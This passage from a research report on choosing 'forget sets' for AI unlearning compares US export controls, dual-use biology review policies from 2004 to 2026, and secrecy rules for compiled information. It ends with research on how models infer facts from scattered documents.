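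The report calls its ranking "obviously arbitrary", and many participants worked for companies that wanted to sell products abroad with less paperwork. Still, the four groups ranked the methods almost identically. They also had evidence that the existing system allocated effort poorly. The export office received more than 200 licence requests a day and appeared to give a routine product sale as much attention as a deal to teach a manufacturing process.

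By the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from American universities. In 1982, a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found a substantial transfer of technology to the Soviet Union, but a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. The panel also found export control "vague in its reach, potentially disruptive, and hard to understand" when officials applied it to science.

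The Corson panel recommended no restrictions on university research unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

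For the few cases that met all four criteria but did not justify classification, the panel proposed written agreements. These could give the government 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish.

These conditions depend on harm, which the exclusions do not, but also on whether a restriction could work. Applying the last condition to a forget set would mean leaving out nearly everything in the open literature, however dangerous, because an adversary could get it elsewhere. That condition makes more sense for a government deciding whether to stop a scientist from sharing research than for a developer, whose concern is whether a model makes the information easier to find and use.

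President Reagan adopted the general approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The aim was to replace a vague middle category with two clear ones, unrestricted and classified. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it, and should preferably make that decision before awarding the grant.

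The directive makes an exception for restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls are based on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* argued at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum, read carefully, contained a loophole that the administration was using to reassert control.

### When publication did not end control

Encryption software, which scrambles messages so outsiders can't read them, was the first serious test of whether the U.S. government could control something anyone could print. Until the 1990s, the government treated most of it as a munition. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about the textbook *Applied Cryptography*. Officials said the book could be exported freely, but a floppy disk containing source code printed in the book could not.

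Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him to get a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case.

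The rehearing never produced a ruling. In January 2000 the government let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials, and a judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. Encryption is still an exception to the usual rule on publication. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from an association of research universities, quotes a rule that encryption software stays under the EAR "even when publicly available". The current EAR text exempts such software only if it meets extra conditions.

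The government argued that encryption code does something when a computer runs it, whereas a description of the method only informs a reader. The difference is real, but anyone could type in the code from Karn's book, and a language model trained on the book would learn much the same thing as one trained on the disk.

The dispute over gun files raised the same problem with physical objects. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for printing parts of a pistol. The State Department asked the group to take them down while it decided whether they were technical data, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times.

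Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the demand violated its right to free speech. The government read the ITAR to mean that posting technical data online without approval is an export and doesn't place the data in the public domain. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction during the lawsuit. It reasoned that the group would lose only time by waiting, whereas files posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever.

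The State Department changed its position in 2018 and settled, but several states sued to stop the settlement, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication of the files again. In 2020 the government moved many firearms to the EAR and wrote a special rule for files used to make guns. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a file stays controlled after someone posts it if it is "ready for insertion" into a machine that will produce a gun or its frame or receiver.

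Unlike most export law, this rule distinguishes information by what someone can do with it directly. It exempts a written explanation of the same part if the explanation is freely available online. The distinction works only while turning an explanation into a working file takes skill, and software is steadily reducing the skill needed.

### Roth and the universities

J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma. He let graduate students from China and Iran work with the project's data, and he took some of the material on a trip to China in 2006 after a university export officer warned against it. In 2008 a jury convicted him on 18 counts, including breaches of the arms export law, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

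Roth argued that the rules didn't cover the work because it was still at the research stage. In 2011 the appeals court held that the government must prove that defendants knew their conduct was unlawful, but not that they knew the item was on the Munitions List. This protects people who make honest mistakes about the law, but does little to help a professor who suspects that a project is controlled and can't tell which parts.

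Roth's case is weak evidence that the boundary is unworkable, because the project had military funding, restrictions on its data and a specific warning. Most researchers face more ordinary difficulties, such as an agency contract that restricts publication. A university that accepts the restriction may lose the fundamental research exclusion for the whole project, and would then have to work out which students may see which results.

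Agencies have repeatedly blurred the line that Directive 189 was meant to set. As national security adviser, Rice promised in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* (2001) that the directive would remain in effect. In March 2002, the Defense Department circulated a draft regulation that would have extended information controls to basic and applied research (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

In 2008 a senior Pentagon official ordered the department's agencies not to restrict unclassified fundamental research. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, the order responded to concern about growing restrictions since the attacks of September 2001. Two years later another official issued a nearly identical memorandum, and the Federation of American Scientists (2010) could not tell why it was needed. The most likely reason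 is that some contract officers were still adding restrictions.

This is better evidence of uncertainty than of overcompliance (following a rule more strictly than it requires). None of these documents reports how many foreign students cautious universities kept off projects, or how many papers scientists decided not to write. Universities do have an incentive to be cautious, since they may be prosecuted for wrongly sharing data but are rarely penalised for wrongly restricting a student.

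A longer list of controlled subjects did not help. In 1982 the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some of the people who had to follow it could not read it. The Corson panel concluded that the list was "not a useful tool" for controlling scientific communication and recommended cutting it drastically. A developer who withholds a filter's categories creates a milder version of this problem for anyone trying to check the filter.

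### The government's case

Officials had reasons to worry about universities. Directive 189 calls university and federal laboratory research a "small but significant target" of Eastern Bloc intelligence. The Corson panel itself reported that the Soviet Union had given intelligence assignments to some exchange visitors, and that some visitors' activities went well beyond their agreed field of study. The panel was particularly concerned about the know-how that people gain by working on a research project for a long time. Deemed export rules address this kind of learning and do not restrict papers.

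As the Bucy report points out, nobody can take back know-how once another country has it, and that country can build on it. A delay may still be valuable. The report treats export controls as a way to preserve lead time, and accepts that other countries will eventually catch up.

On this view, exempting published science is a sensible use of limited effort, because export officers can do more good by examining a contract to teach a manufacturing process than by reading journals. The Constitution already limits government control of publication, and the Corson panel observed that information available inside the United States is, in practice, also available abroad.

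### What the publication line means for a forget set

Language models learn mostly from published text, which export controls usually exclude. Almost any research paper, including those in WMDP's biology forget set, is outside both sets of rules if a reader can get it from a library or an open subscription. A developer who used these rules, including their exclusions, to decide what to remove would have a nearly empty forget set.

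Li and colleagues dropped every question from the WMDP benchmark that a specialist flagged as sensitive, and had two more experts judge the sensitivity of each biology and chemistry question. Outside lawyers then helped assess whether publishing the benchmark would comply with the ITAR and the EAR.

This process is good evidence that Li and colleagues could responsibly release the questions, but poor evidence that the questions mark the boundaries of hazardous knowledge, because each stage could only remove sensitive material. The lawyers checked whether publication would break export law, and that check doesn't measure how much a model's knowledge would help an attacker. A dangerous method from an open journal could easily pass it.

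Published text may also no longer be as harmless as the Bucy report assumed. The report ranked literature low because readers can't ask it questions. A chatbot trained on the same literature can answer a user's specific question, then answer follow-up questions based on what happened when the user tried its advice. This is close to what the report described as the most effective kind of transfer. A model still can't stand beside someone in a laboratory, and a 1976 ranking based on jet engines and semiconductors can't establish how useful its help is. But the argument for ignoring published text depended partly on how people could use it, and chatbots have changed that.

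Recent attempts to apply export rules to AI have mostly concerned things other than technical knowledge. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the models had learned. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

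The August 2026 definitions of technology, technical data and published information don't mention AI models, so a company that trains a model on unpublished controlled drawings has to reason from the general wording. Technology can take any form, including electronic media. If the model could reproduce the drawings, giving a foreign engineer access to it might well count as a release. It is harder to say whether the weights are controlled if the model has learned the drawings only partly and can't reproduce them. For that company, at least, export law would be a useful guide to the forget set, because the drawings are already on its list of controlled documents and aren't publicly available.

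## How does review of dual-use research pick out dangerous biology, and where has it failed?

Export rules don't cover most biology, because biologists publish their results and the rules largely exempt published research. The United States reviews risky biology experiments through a separate system. Reviewers try to identify dual-use research of concern (DURC), ideally before the work begins. DURC is life-science research whose results someone could misapply, with little change, to cause serious harm.

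Review of dual-use research resembles the task of defining a forget set more closely than secrecy or export control does, because it covers much the same biology and deals with knowledge that scientists normally publish. Officials have also redefined what it covers several times since 2012, so we can compare what different wordings caught and missed.

### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2001 Australian researchers described an altered mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but smallpox belongs to the same family of viruses, and biologists argued over whether the journal should have printed the paper. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) examined this and two other disputed papers. It is usually called the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led its committee. The committee found that no review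 body in any country had the authority to weigh an experiment's possible misuse against its benefits before the work began.

It proposed that scientists review any experiment with microbes that would do one of seven things:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more virulent, meaning more able to cause disease
- help a microbe spread
- change a microbe's host range, the set of species it can infect
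- help a microbe escape detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

These classes apply to any microbe, including undiscovered ones. They identify experiments that need discussion, most of which would then go ahead. The National Academies committee thought that only experts could weigh the risks, case by case, and that an expert in one field might misjudge results in another. It also insisted that nobody should treat the classes as a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" research, because vague restrictions could drive scientists away from work on defences against biological attack. Using the seven classes as a forget set would delete everything that the committee wanted people to discuss.

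Under the proposal, researchers would say on a form whether their project fell into one of the classes. A local biosafety committee, which most research universities already had for genetic engineering, would review it and send hard cases to a national committee. Journals would decide for themselves what to publish. The Fink committee wanted the main review to come early because scientists often share results at meetings long before they submit a paper.

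### The H5N1 papers

Several years passed before the government turned these classes into a rule for funders or universities. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not spread easily between them. Both groups had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study human flu. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had helped pay for the work.

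The experiments clearly belonged to the Fink report's class of work that makes a pathogen spread more easily, but serious review began only after they were finished and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal committee that the Fink report had recommended creating, advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

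The board reversed its position after the researchers had revised their papers and it had heard new evidence, including that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than members had understood. There was also no practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that experts can't judge such work consistently. A clearer failure was that the board reviewed the experiments after they were finished, when it could no longer suggest a safer design and could only advise on how much to publish.

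The case also shows why the boundary is hard to draw. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature on such experiments in *High Risk Research* (2026). Some of the sources describe the H5N1 papers as valuable because they identified the types of mutation that could let the virus spread more easily among people. Officials watching for a natural pandemic want that information, but someone trying to cause a pandemic might want it too.

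### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government issued its first general rule in the same week as the board's reversal. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), a project counted as DURC only if it passed three tests:

1. It involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax.
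2. It produced, aimed to produce, or could reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects.
3. Its results could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat with broad consequences.

The seven effects came largely from the Fink report. Officials replaced the report's class on weapons with more specific wording about making an agent more stable or easier to disseminate. They also added two effects: making a host population more susceptible, and recreating a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated. The effect on vaccines excluded work with a clinical or agricultural justification.

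The agent list made the biggest difference to the boundary, because an experiment with a microbe not on the list needed no review under this policy, whatever its effect. The third test still required judgement, but only for the small set of projects that had passed the first two.

At first the funding agencies reviewed their own projects. If they could not reduce a risk by changing the experiment or adding precautions, they could refuse to fund the work, classify it under the Reagan directive on open research, or ask the researchers to cut details from a paper. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities a larger role. The investigator flagged a project that might be covered, a university committee assessed it and drafted a plan to reduce the risks, and the funder approved the plan.

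Officials had asked the public whether to widen the boundary. Of the 18 comments on this, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured expansion, according to the *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. One respondent suggested dropping the agent list and reviewing all research that had any of the seven effects. The office kept the list because many universities had never done this kind of review and needed a well-defined place to start. Twelve years later, the government adopted something close to that respondent's idea.

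### What the list missed

Two of the three papers the Fink committee had examined fell outside the new boundary, because neither mousepox nor poliovirus was among the 15 agents. A newer case, published in January 2018, attracted more attention. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had used synthetic DNA to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was probably extinct in nature. The team wanted to develop a better smallpox vaccine, but critics feared that the work had also made recreating smallpox look easier.

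Both forms of the smallpox virus were on the list but horsepox was not, so the effect about recreating extinct agents did not apply. This is good evidence that a list of dangerous agents can miss dangerous knowledge about a less dangerous relative. However, a longer list would not have brought the project under the US policy, because the work took place in Canada and a private company funded it.

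Lists can also miss an agent widely known to be important. All 15 agents came from a longer list of "select agents", which laboratories may hold only under strict federal rules. When COVID-19 appeared, officials hesitated to add its virus to the longer list. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), they said the extra reporting and inspections would burden the places diagnosing and treating patients, and the law let them suspend those requirements for no more than 60 days. In 2021 they instead added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses.

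An official list may leave out a virus for reasons unrelated to its danger, such as keeping clinics open. Adding a virus to a forget set would not close any clinics, so developers who borrow an official list need not copy its omissions.

### The few projects that reached federal review

Alongside the agent list, the government tried a boundary based on outcomes. In 2014 it paused funding for gain-of-function research on flu, SARS and MERS viruses, but only for work that officials expected to make the viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH identified 21 affected projects. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Kuiken, 2022) defines a gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, so the term by itself covers a great deal of ordinary biology.

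In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a review of "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that had been made more transmissible or virulent and were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The definition did not list specific agents. If a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen, the funder had to refer it to a group of experts in the department.

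By September 2022 funders had referred three proposals, all on flu and all from the same NIH institute. By July 2025 they had referred a total of four. During roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the DURC list. Most research on a dangerous agent doesn't try to enhance it, so the small number of referrals doesn't prove that funders were hiding risky work. The definition may have been very narrow. The advisory board took that view in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. It warned that requiring a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent could cause reviewers to overlook some research.

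GAO found that the department's experts could review only what a funder sent them, so they could not find out what funders had missed. This problem would have existed under any definition. The department also kept the group's membership secret and did not explain how it applied its criteria. Officials said they were protecting staff, some of whom had received threats. GAO asked for a clear standard for referrals and more openness, but the department had done neither by December 2025.

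Review did affect the four projects that reached it. Researchers modified three or removed parts of them, and the fourth received no funding.

### The broader policy of 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two approaches. Its first category kept an agent list but made it much longer, covering every select agent, every pathogen in the highest of NIH's four risk groups, and most of those in the group below. If nobody had classified a pathogen yet, the university would determine what level of laboratory containment it needed, and the policy applied if that was one of the two highest levels. The policy also increased the number of effects from seven to nine.

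The second category covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that the experiment would make capable of causing one, without limiting them to a list. Moderate to severe disease was enough to qualify, whereas the 2017 definition had required high virulence. These projects went through a department-level review as well as reviews by the university and the funder.

The policy also loosened the definition of DURC. The 2012 definition required a threat with "broad potential consequences", and the 2024 policy dropped the word "broad". Results now counted if someone could misuse them with "no, or only minor, modification". The mandatory rules still excluded work on computer models, but the policy offered voluntary guidance on it.

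Universities never had to fully apply this policy. In May 2025, just as it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. NIH soon suspended funding for what the order called "dangerous gain-of-function research".

### The 2026 policy

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It has no agent list. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves, or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund such research, whereas the earlier policies allowed DURC to continue with precautions.

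The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects of 2012, but with fewer limits. The exception for clinical or agricultural justification is gone, although reviewers should still weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its potential harm. Recreating any extinct agent now counts, so recreating horsepox would meet this part of the definition.

The term "biological agent" is also very broad, covering any microbe that can harm a living organism or spoil food. It includes phages, which are viruses that infect and kill bacteria and that doctors sometimes use against infections. A scientist who adapts a phage to attack a different bacterium has altered its host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. Only the test of consequences keeps this work from counting as dangerous gain-of-function research.

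That test therefore largely replaces the agent list in determining which research is covered. The policy defines significant negative consequences as "substantially negative" effects on areas such as public health, agriculture or the economy, which is close to circular. Its examples are more useful, and include trade losses in an important farm product and a surge of patients that impairs the health system. The effects can also include an information hazard, which is harm from spreading true information. Work on a virus that is harmless to people could therefore qualify because of what others might learn from the experiment, which was the main worry about the horsepox research.

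The policy has a category between prohibited and ordinary research for "potential" dangerous research, which "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes. The government may fund this research after a review confirms that it is not prohibited. Whether research is prohibited or can be funded therefore depends largely on the difference between a substantial risk and a potential result, but the policy does not define "substantial risk".

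Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a country that the government considers a threat. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a group of officials will monitor AI in biology instead. The exemption makes sense in a policy about experiments, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it. A developer can't apply the same exemption to a forget set, because a forget set consists entirely of information.

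### Who decides under the 2026 policy

Investigators still judge their own work first, but they must now state in writing whether it meets either definition. If it might, they and a university committee of at least five experts compare the risks with the benefits and plan changes to keep the work within the rules. A university official certifies the application. The funder then checks these statements and looks for projects the university missed.

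A single independent, government-wide body reviews potential cases that a funder wants to support and should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. Each year it may also randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which investigators state that their research is not covered.

The audits could fix the problem that GAO found in the earlier system by letting reviewers estimate how much dangerous research the first stage misses. But the words "may" and "up to" also allow the review body to audit nothing. The builders of AI filters have mostly lacked this kind of check. Chen and colleagues, for example, sampled only text that Anthropic's filter had flagged.

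Penalties could also affect which projects are flagged as dangerous. An investigator who deliberately and falsely declares that a project is not dangerous, or fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. There is no comparable penalty for flagging harmless work. This gives researchers a reason to flag doubtful projects, but flagging brings delay and perhaps a ban, so some may choose a different subject.

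Officials see the policy as overdue. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone involved in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that the government will hold them accountable. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change for biologists as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

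Scientists have been more divided. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some who want stricter rules worry that the vague wording will make it harder to know which studies the government will fund. Some of that uncertainty may be temporary, since the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. Guidance can supply examples and thresholds, but it can't remove the need to predict consequences.

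### Do reviewers agree with one another?

A boundary based on outcomes works only if different people apply it roughly the same way. The obvious test is to give the same proposals to several committees and count how often they agree. Nobody seems to have published such a test for dual-use research, so the evidence is indirect.

Officials and experts have disagreed about whether the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the 2017 framework is clear. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean that a dangerous result was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. Health department officials agreed that the wording was open to interpretation. NIH officials called it clear, but the NIH institute that funded most of this kind of research had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer doubtful cases.

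The 2024 policy finally defined the phrase as a "non-trivial likelihood," as judged by relevant experts, which excluded results that were possible but highly unlikely. Both readings that GAO had heard were much narrower, so funders using either one would have left out projects that the government later said it wanted to review. The 2026 policy defines "has the potential" in almost the same way.

In October 2024, Gillum, Knight and Vogel held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers (*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, 2025). Participants found the 2024 policy poorly written and said its key terms were open to interpretation. One wanted clearer communication so that two institutions with the "same set of rules" would not apply them differently. The organisers had invited the participants, and the policy had not yet taken effect, so the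 workshop is better evidence of confusion than of inconsistent decisions.

Experts also disagree about the benefits they are supposed to weigh. When GAO interviewed eight specialists, seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens. Four said it had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and the other four disagreed. Eight people can't represent a field, but a committee's judgment of a project would probably depend on which of these views its members held.

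Institutions also vary in resources. MITRE (2023), a non-profit company that runs research centers for the government, pointed out that some universities have whole biosafety departments while others have one person. It expected that subjective criteria would lead some institutions to miss risky projects and others to send everything to the funder.

### What each version would do with the same cases

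The table applies four versions of the rule to work mentioned above, regardless of who funded it or where it took place. No agency has ruled on most of these combinations, so the entries are interpretations of the rule's wording.

| Case | Fink report, 2004 | 2012 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 in ferrets | Review | Review | Review | Almost certainly covered |
| Altered mousepox | Review | Outside | Probably outside | Depends on consequences |
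| Recreated horsepox | Unclear | Outside | Probably outside | Depends on consequences |
| Phage adapted to a new bacterium | Probably outside | Outside | Outside | Almost certainly outside, but only because of consequences |

The 2012 policy is the clearest about what it covers, but it misses two of the three disputed experiments. The much longer 2024 list would probably have missed the same two. The 2026 policy could cover them, but someone has to judge whether it does, and make the same judgment about phages and much other harmless work.

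### The same rules applied to text

Used as a labelling rule, the 2012 policy would mark a passage for removal if it concerns a listed agent and describes one of the seven effects. Two readers would rarely disagree about which agent a passage concerns, and a computer could check this. A newspaper report on an Ebola outbreak would stay in the training data because it describes none of the effects. The rule is more selective than O'Brien and colleagues' term list, which removed documents for their vocabulary alone. But it would also leave in a passage that explains a general method without naming an agent, or one about an unlisted relative of a listed agent.

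The 2024 list would catch more text, and developers could update it from lists that government specialists already maintain, but it would still depend on agents' names. The effects test matters more as the list grows, because many of the added agents appear in ordinary medical writing.

The Fink report's classes would flag text by what it teaches someone to do to a microbe, regardless of which microbe. They would cover the mousepox paper and probably many papers by vaccine researchers, who have to study how microbes escape immunity. The National Academies committee could accept such broad classes because a person would review each case and usually approve it. A filter that applied the same classes automatically would remove everything they cover.

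The 2026 policy adds a test that could keep most of that harmless text from being removed, but it is the hardest of the tests to apply to a passage. A review committee can question the investigator and ask for a different experiment, while a labeller has to guess from a few paragraphs what readers might do with them, and perhaps repeat this millions of times. Anthropic's written constitutions resemble this kind of rule, and adding a model that followed one did not improve the company's filter.

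Published papers are easier to judge than proposals in one respect, because they usually report what an experiment produced. Reviewers of a proposal have to predict the result, which is why the wording "reasonably anticipated" caused so much trouble. A labeller can often tell from the paper whether an outcome occurred, though judging its consequences is harder.

Testing either kind of rule before anyone relies on it takes little effort. MITRE checked a proposed definition of pandemic pathogens against familiar diseases and found that it included anthrax, excluded the common cold, and left HIV uncertain. A developer could test a labelling rule the same way on papers that specialists have already argued about, and would learn where the wording is unclear before a classifier applies the rule to millions of documents.

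## Can harmless pieces add up to forbidden knowledge?

Harmless pieces can add up to forbidden knowledge, and judging them one at a time can't prevent it. Suppose a developer removes every document that states some fact F, but F also follows from three other facts, each in a different document. None of those three documents states F, so the developer keeps them all, and anyone who reads them together can work F out. More accurate labelling wouldn't help, because each document was already labelled correctly.

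### Secrets made of public facts

The White House order on official secrets lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that would qualify as secret and that the separate items do not reveal.

The arrival date of the *Heron*, the imaginary supply ship, is Confidential. One public notice says that the ship is taking a new generator to a polar station, and another gives the day the station will install it. Together they reveal roughly when the ship will arrive, so an official could classify a document that combines them. A document that only lists public facts in alphabetical order would stay unclassified. DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, part of basic training for military staff, warns that unclassified information may become classified when someone aggregates it.

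Quist (1991), writing under an earlier order in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued that officials should almost never classify a compilation of unclassified pieces. If the pieces are public, an adversary can assemble them too, so marking one assembled copy secret protects nothing. Quist relied on what officials call the keystone principle, which forbids dividing a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If public pieces together reveal a secret, someone misjudged at least one of them, and officials should classify that piece. In the *Heron*'s case, the station should not have announced the installation day.

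Quist also reasoned that releasing one unclassified item does no damage, so releasing any number of them together does none. This assumes that damage adds up item by item, but the two notices about the generator become harmful when combined.

He treated a compilation differently if its compiler had used expert judgement to select the reliable items or comment on them, because that judgement is new information and may be secret. His examples include technical handbooks and review articles. A chatbot that picks out the relevant findings and explains which to trust is doing something closer to expert compilation than to clerical work.

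Courts have ruled both ways. In a case decided in 1982, a reporter asked the Army for readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under Army rules, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, pointing out that different people could request them one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed, largely out of deference to the Army. By then, the Army had changed its rules to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, the remedy that Quist recommends.

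The rule's main weakness is that it has no natural limit. Quist repeats a puzzle from another specialist, in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. The puzzle is whether the locations of 23 silos, or 499, should be secret. The order's condition doesn't settle this, because each silo adds one more location and no particular silo creates a new relationship. Limiting which facts count as pieces is just as hard, since almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others.

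### The Nth Country Experiment

From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, tested whether physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one using only public information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The "Nth country" was whichever country might acquire nuclear weapons next.

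Records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, describe how it worked. The laboratory began it with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the open scientific literature, unclassified reports in the laboratory's library, and its computers, but no secret information. Their supervisors communicated with them only in writing, so that they couldn't tell from a supervisor's facial expression that they were on the right track.

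The laboratory planned a one-year project, but it took three. The physicists produced a design they considered credible. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them after their final briefing that it would have worked.

This is good evidence that a skilled team could design a weapon on paper from the open literature of the 1960s, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. The three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Nobody built the design, and the National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to a weapon.

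The physicists needed security clearances because any weapon design they worked out would fall under the born-secret rule, later at issue in the *Progressive* case. The Department of Energy still withholds the list of publications they consulted. Anyone could read those publications, but the list would show which ones three capable people had found useful. Quist thought this kind of expert selection could properly be secret.

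### What a model infers from scattered documents

The physicists spent three years finding and connecting the pieces. A language model is trained on a large share of the open literature, and it may connect some of the pieces without anyone asking it to.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now well behind current models. In one experiment they gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances from these places to other cities. No training document identified which city a code name stood for. All the other cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't infer the answer from a nearby city. The model then scored well above the baseline on questions about which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

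In other tests, models worked out how biased a coin was from the results of single tosses, and what a mathematical function did from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, but the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some functions.

So a model may still learn a fact even if every statement of it is deleted. But the city test was easy in two ways. The model was trained on about 5,000 clues for each place, all of the same kind, and it had already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to attach a new label to that knowledge. Clues to a hazardous procedure would probably be fewer and less uniform, and the procedure might not match anything the model had already learned.

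Later work found that models can also infer things about their own training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained only to choose risky options later called themselves risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models also absorb more from a source if other training data supports its claims. Scattered clues could then be more useful to a model, since the model would give more weight to the reliable ones. Neither finding concerns dangerous science, and the strongest models of late 2026 are probably better at such inference than those tested.

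### Which deletions would block a conclusion?

Suppose a model knows three permitted facts about the *Heron*'s voyage. The ship leaves port at noon on Monday, it travels at 10 knots (nautical miles per hour), and the polar station is 240 nautical miles away. The voyage therefore takes 24 hours, and the ship arrives at noon on Tuesday, which is the forbidden fact, F. Removing any one of the three premises blocks this conclusion.

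To compare the costs, suppose the model also knows the speed of a ferry, and that it should still be able to answer six permitted questions:

- When does the *Heron* leave?
- How fast is it?
- How far away is the station?
- How long does the *Heron* take to get there?
- How long would the ferry take to get there?
- Which ship is faster?

| Facts removed | Can the model still work out F? | Permitted questions lost |
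|---|---|---|
| F only | Yes | 0 |
| F and the departure time | No | 1 |
| F and the *Heron*'s speed | No | 3 |
| F and the distance | No | 3 |
| F and all three premises | No | 6 |

Removing the departure time does the least damage, because no other permitted answer depends on it. But if the model has also read the two notices about the generator, it can still estimate the arrival date, so the developer has to remove one of those notices as well. In general, the developer has to find every independent route to F and delete something from each one.

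Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the general condition for success:

$$F \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

K is the set of facts the model knows, U is the set the developer removes, and R is the set of rules for deriving facts from one another. Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. A deletion set is minimal if removing it makes F underivable, but putting back any fact in it would make F derivable again. Without the generator notices, the *Heron* example has three minimal sets, each containing F and one premise. They are the same size, but removing one of them loses far less useful knowledge than removing either of the others.

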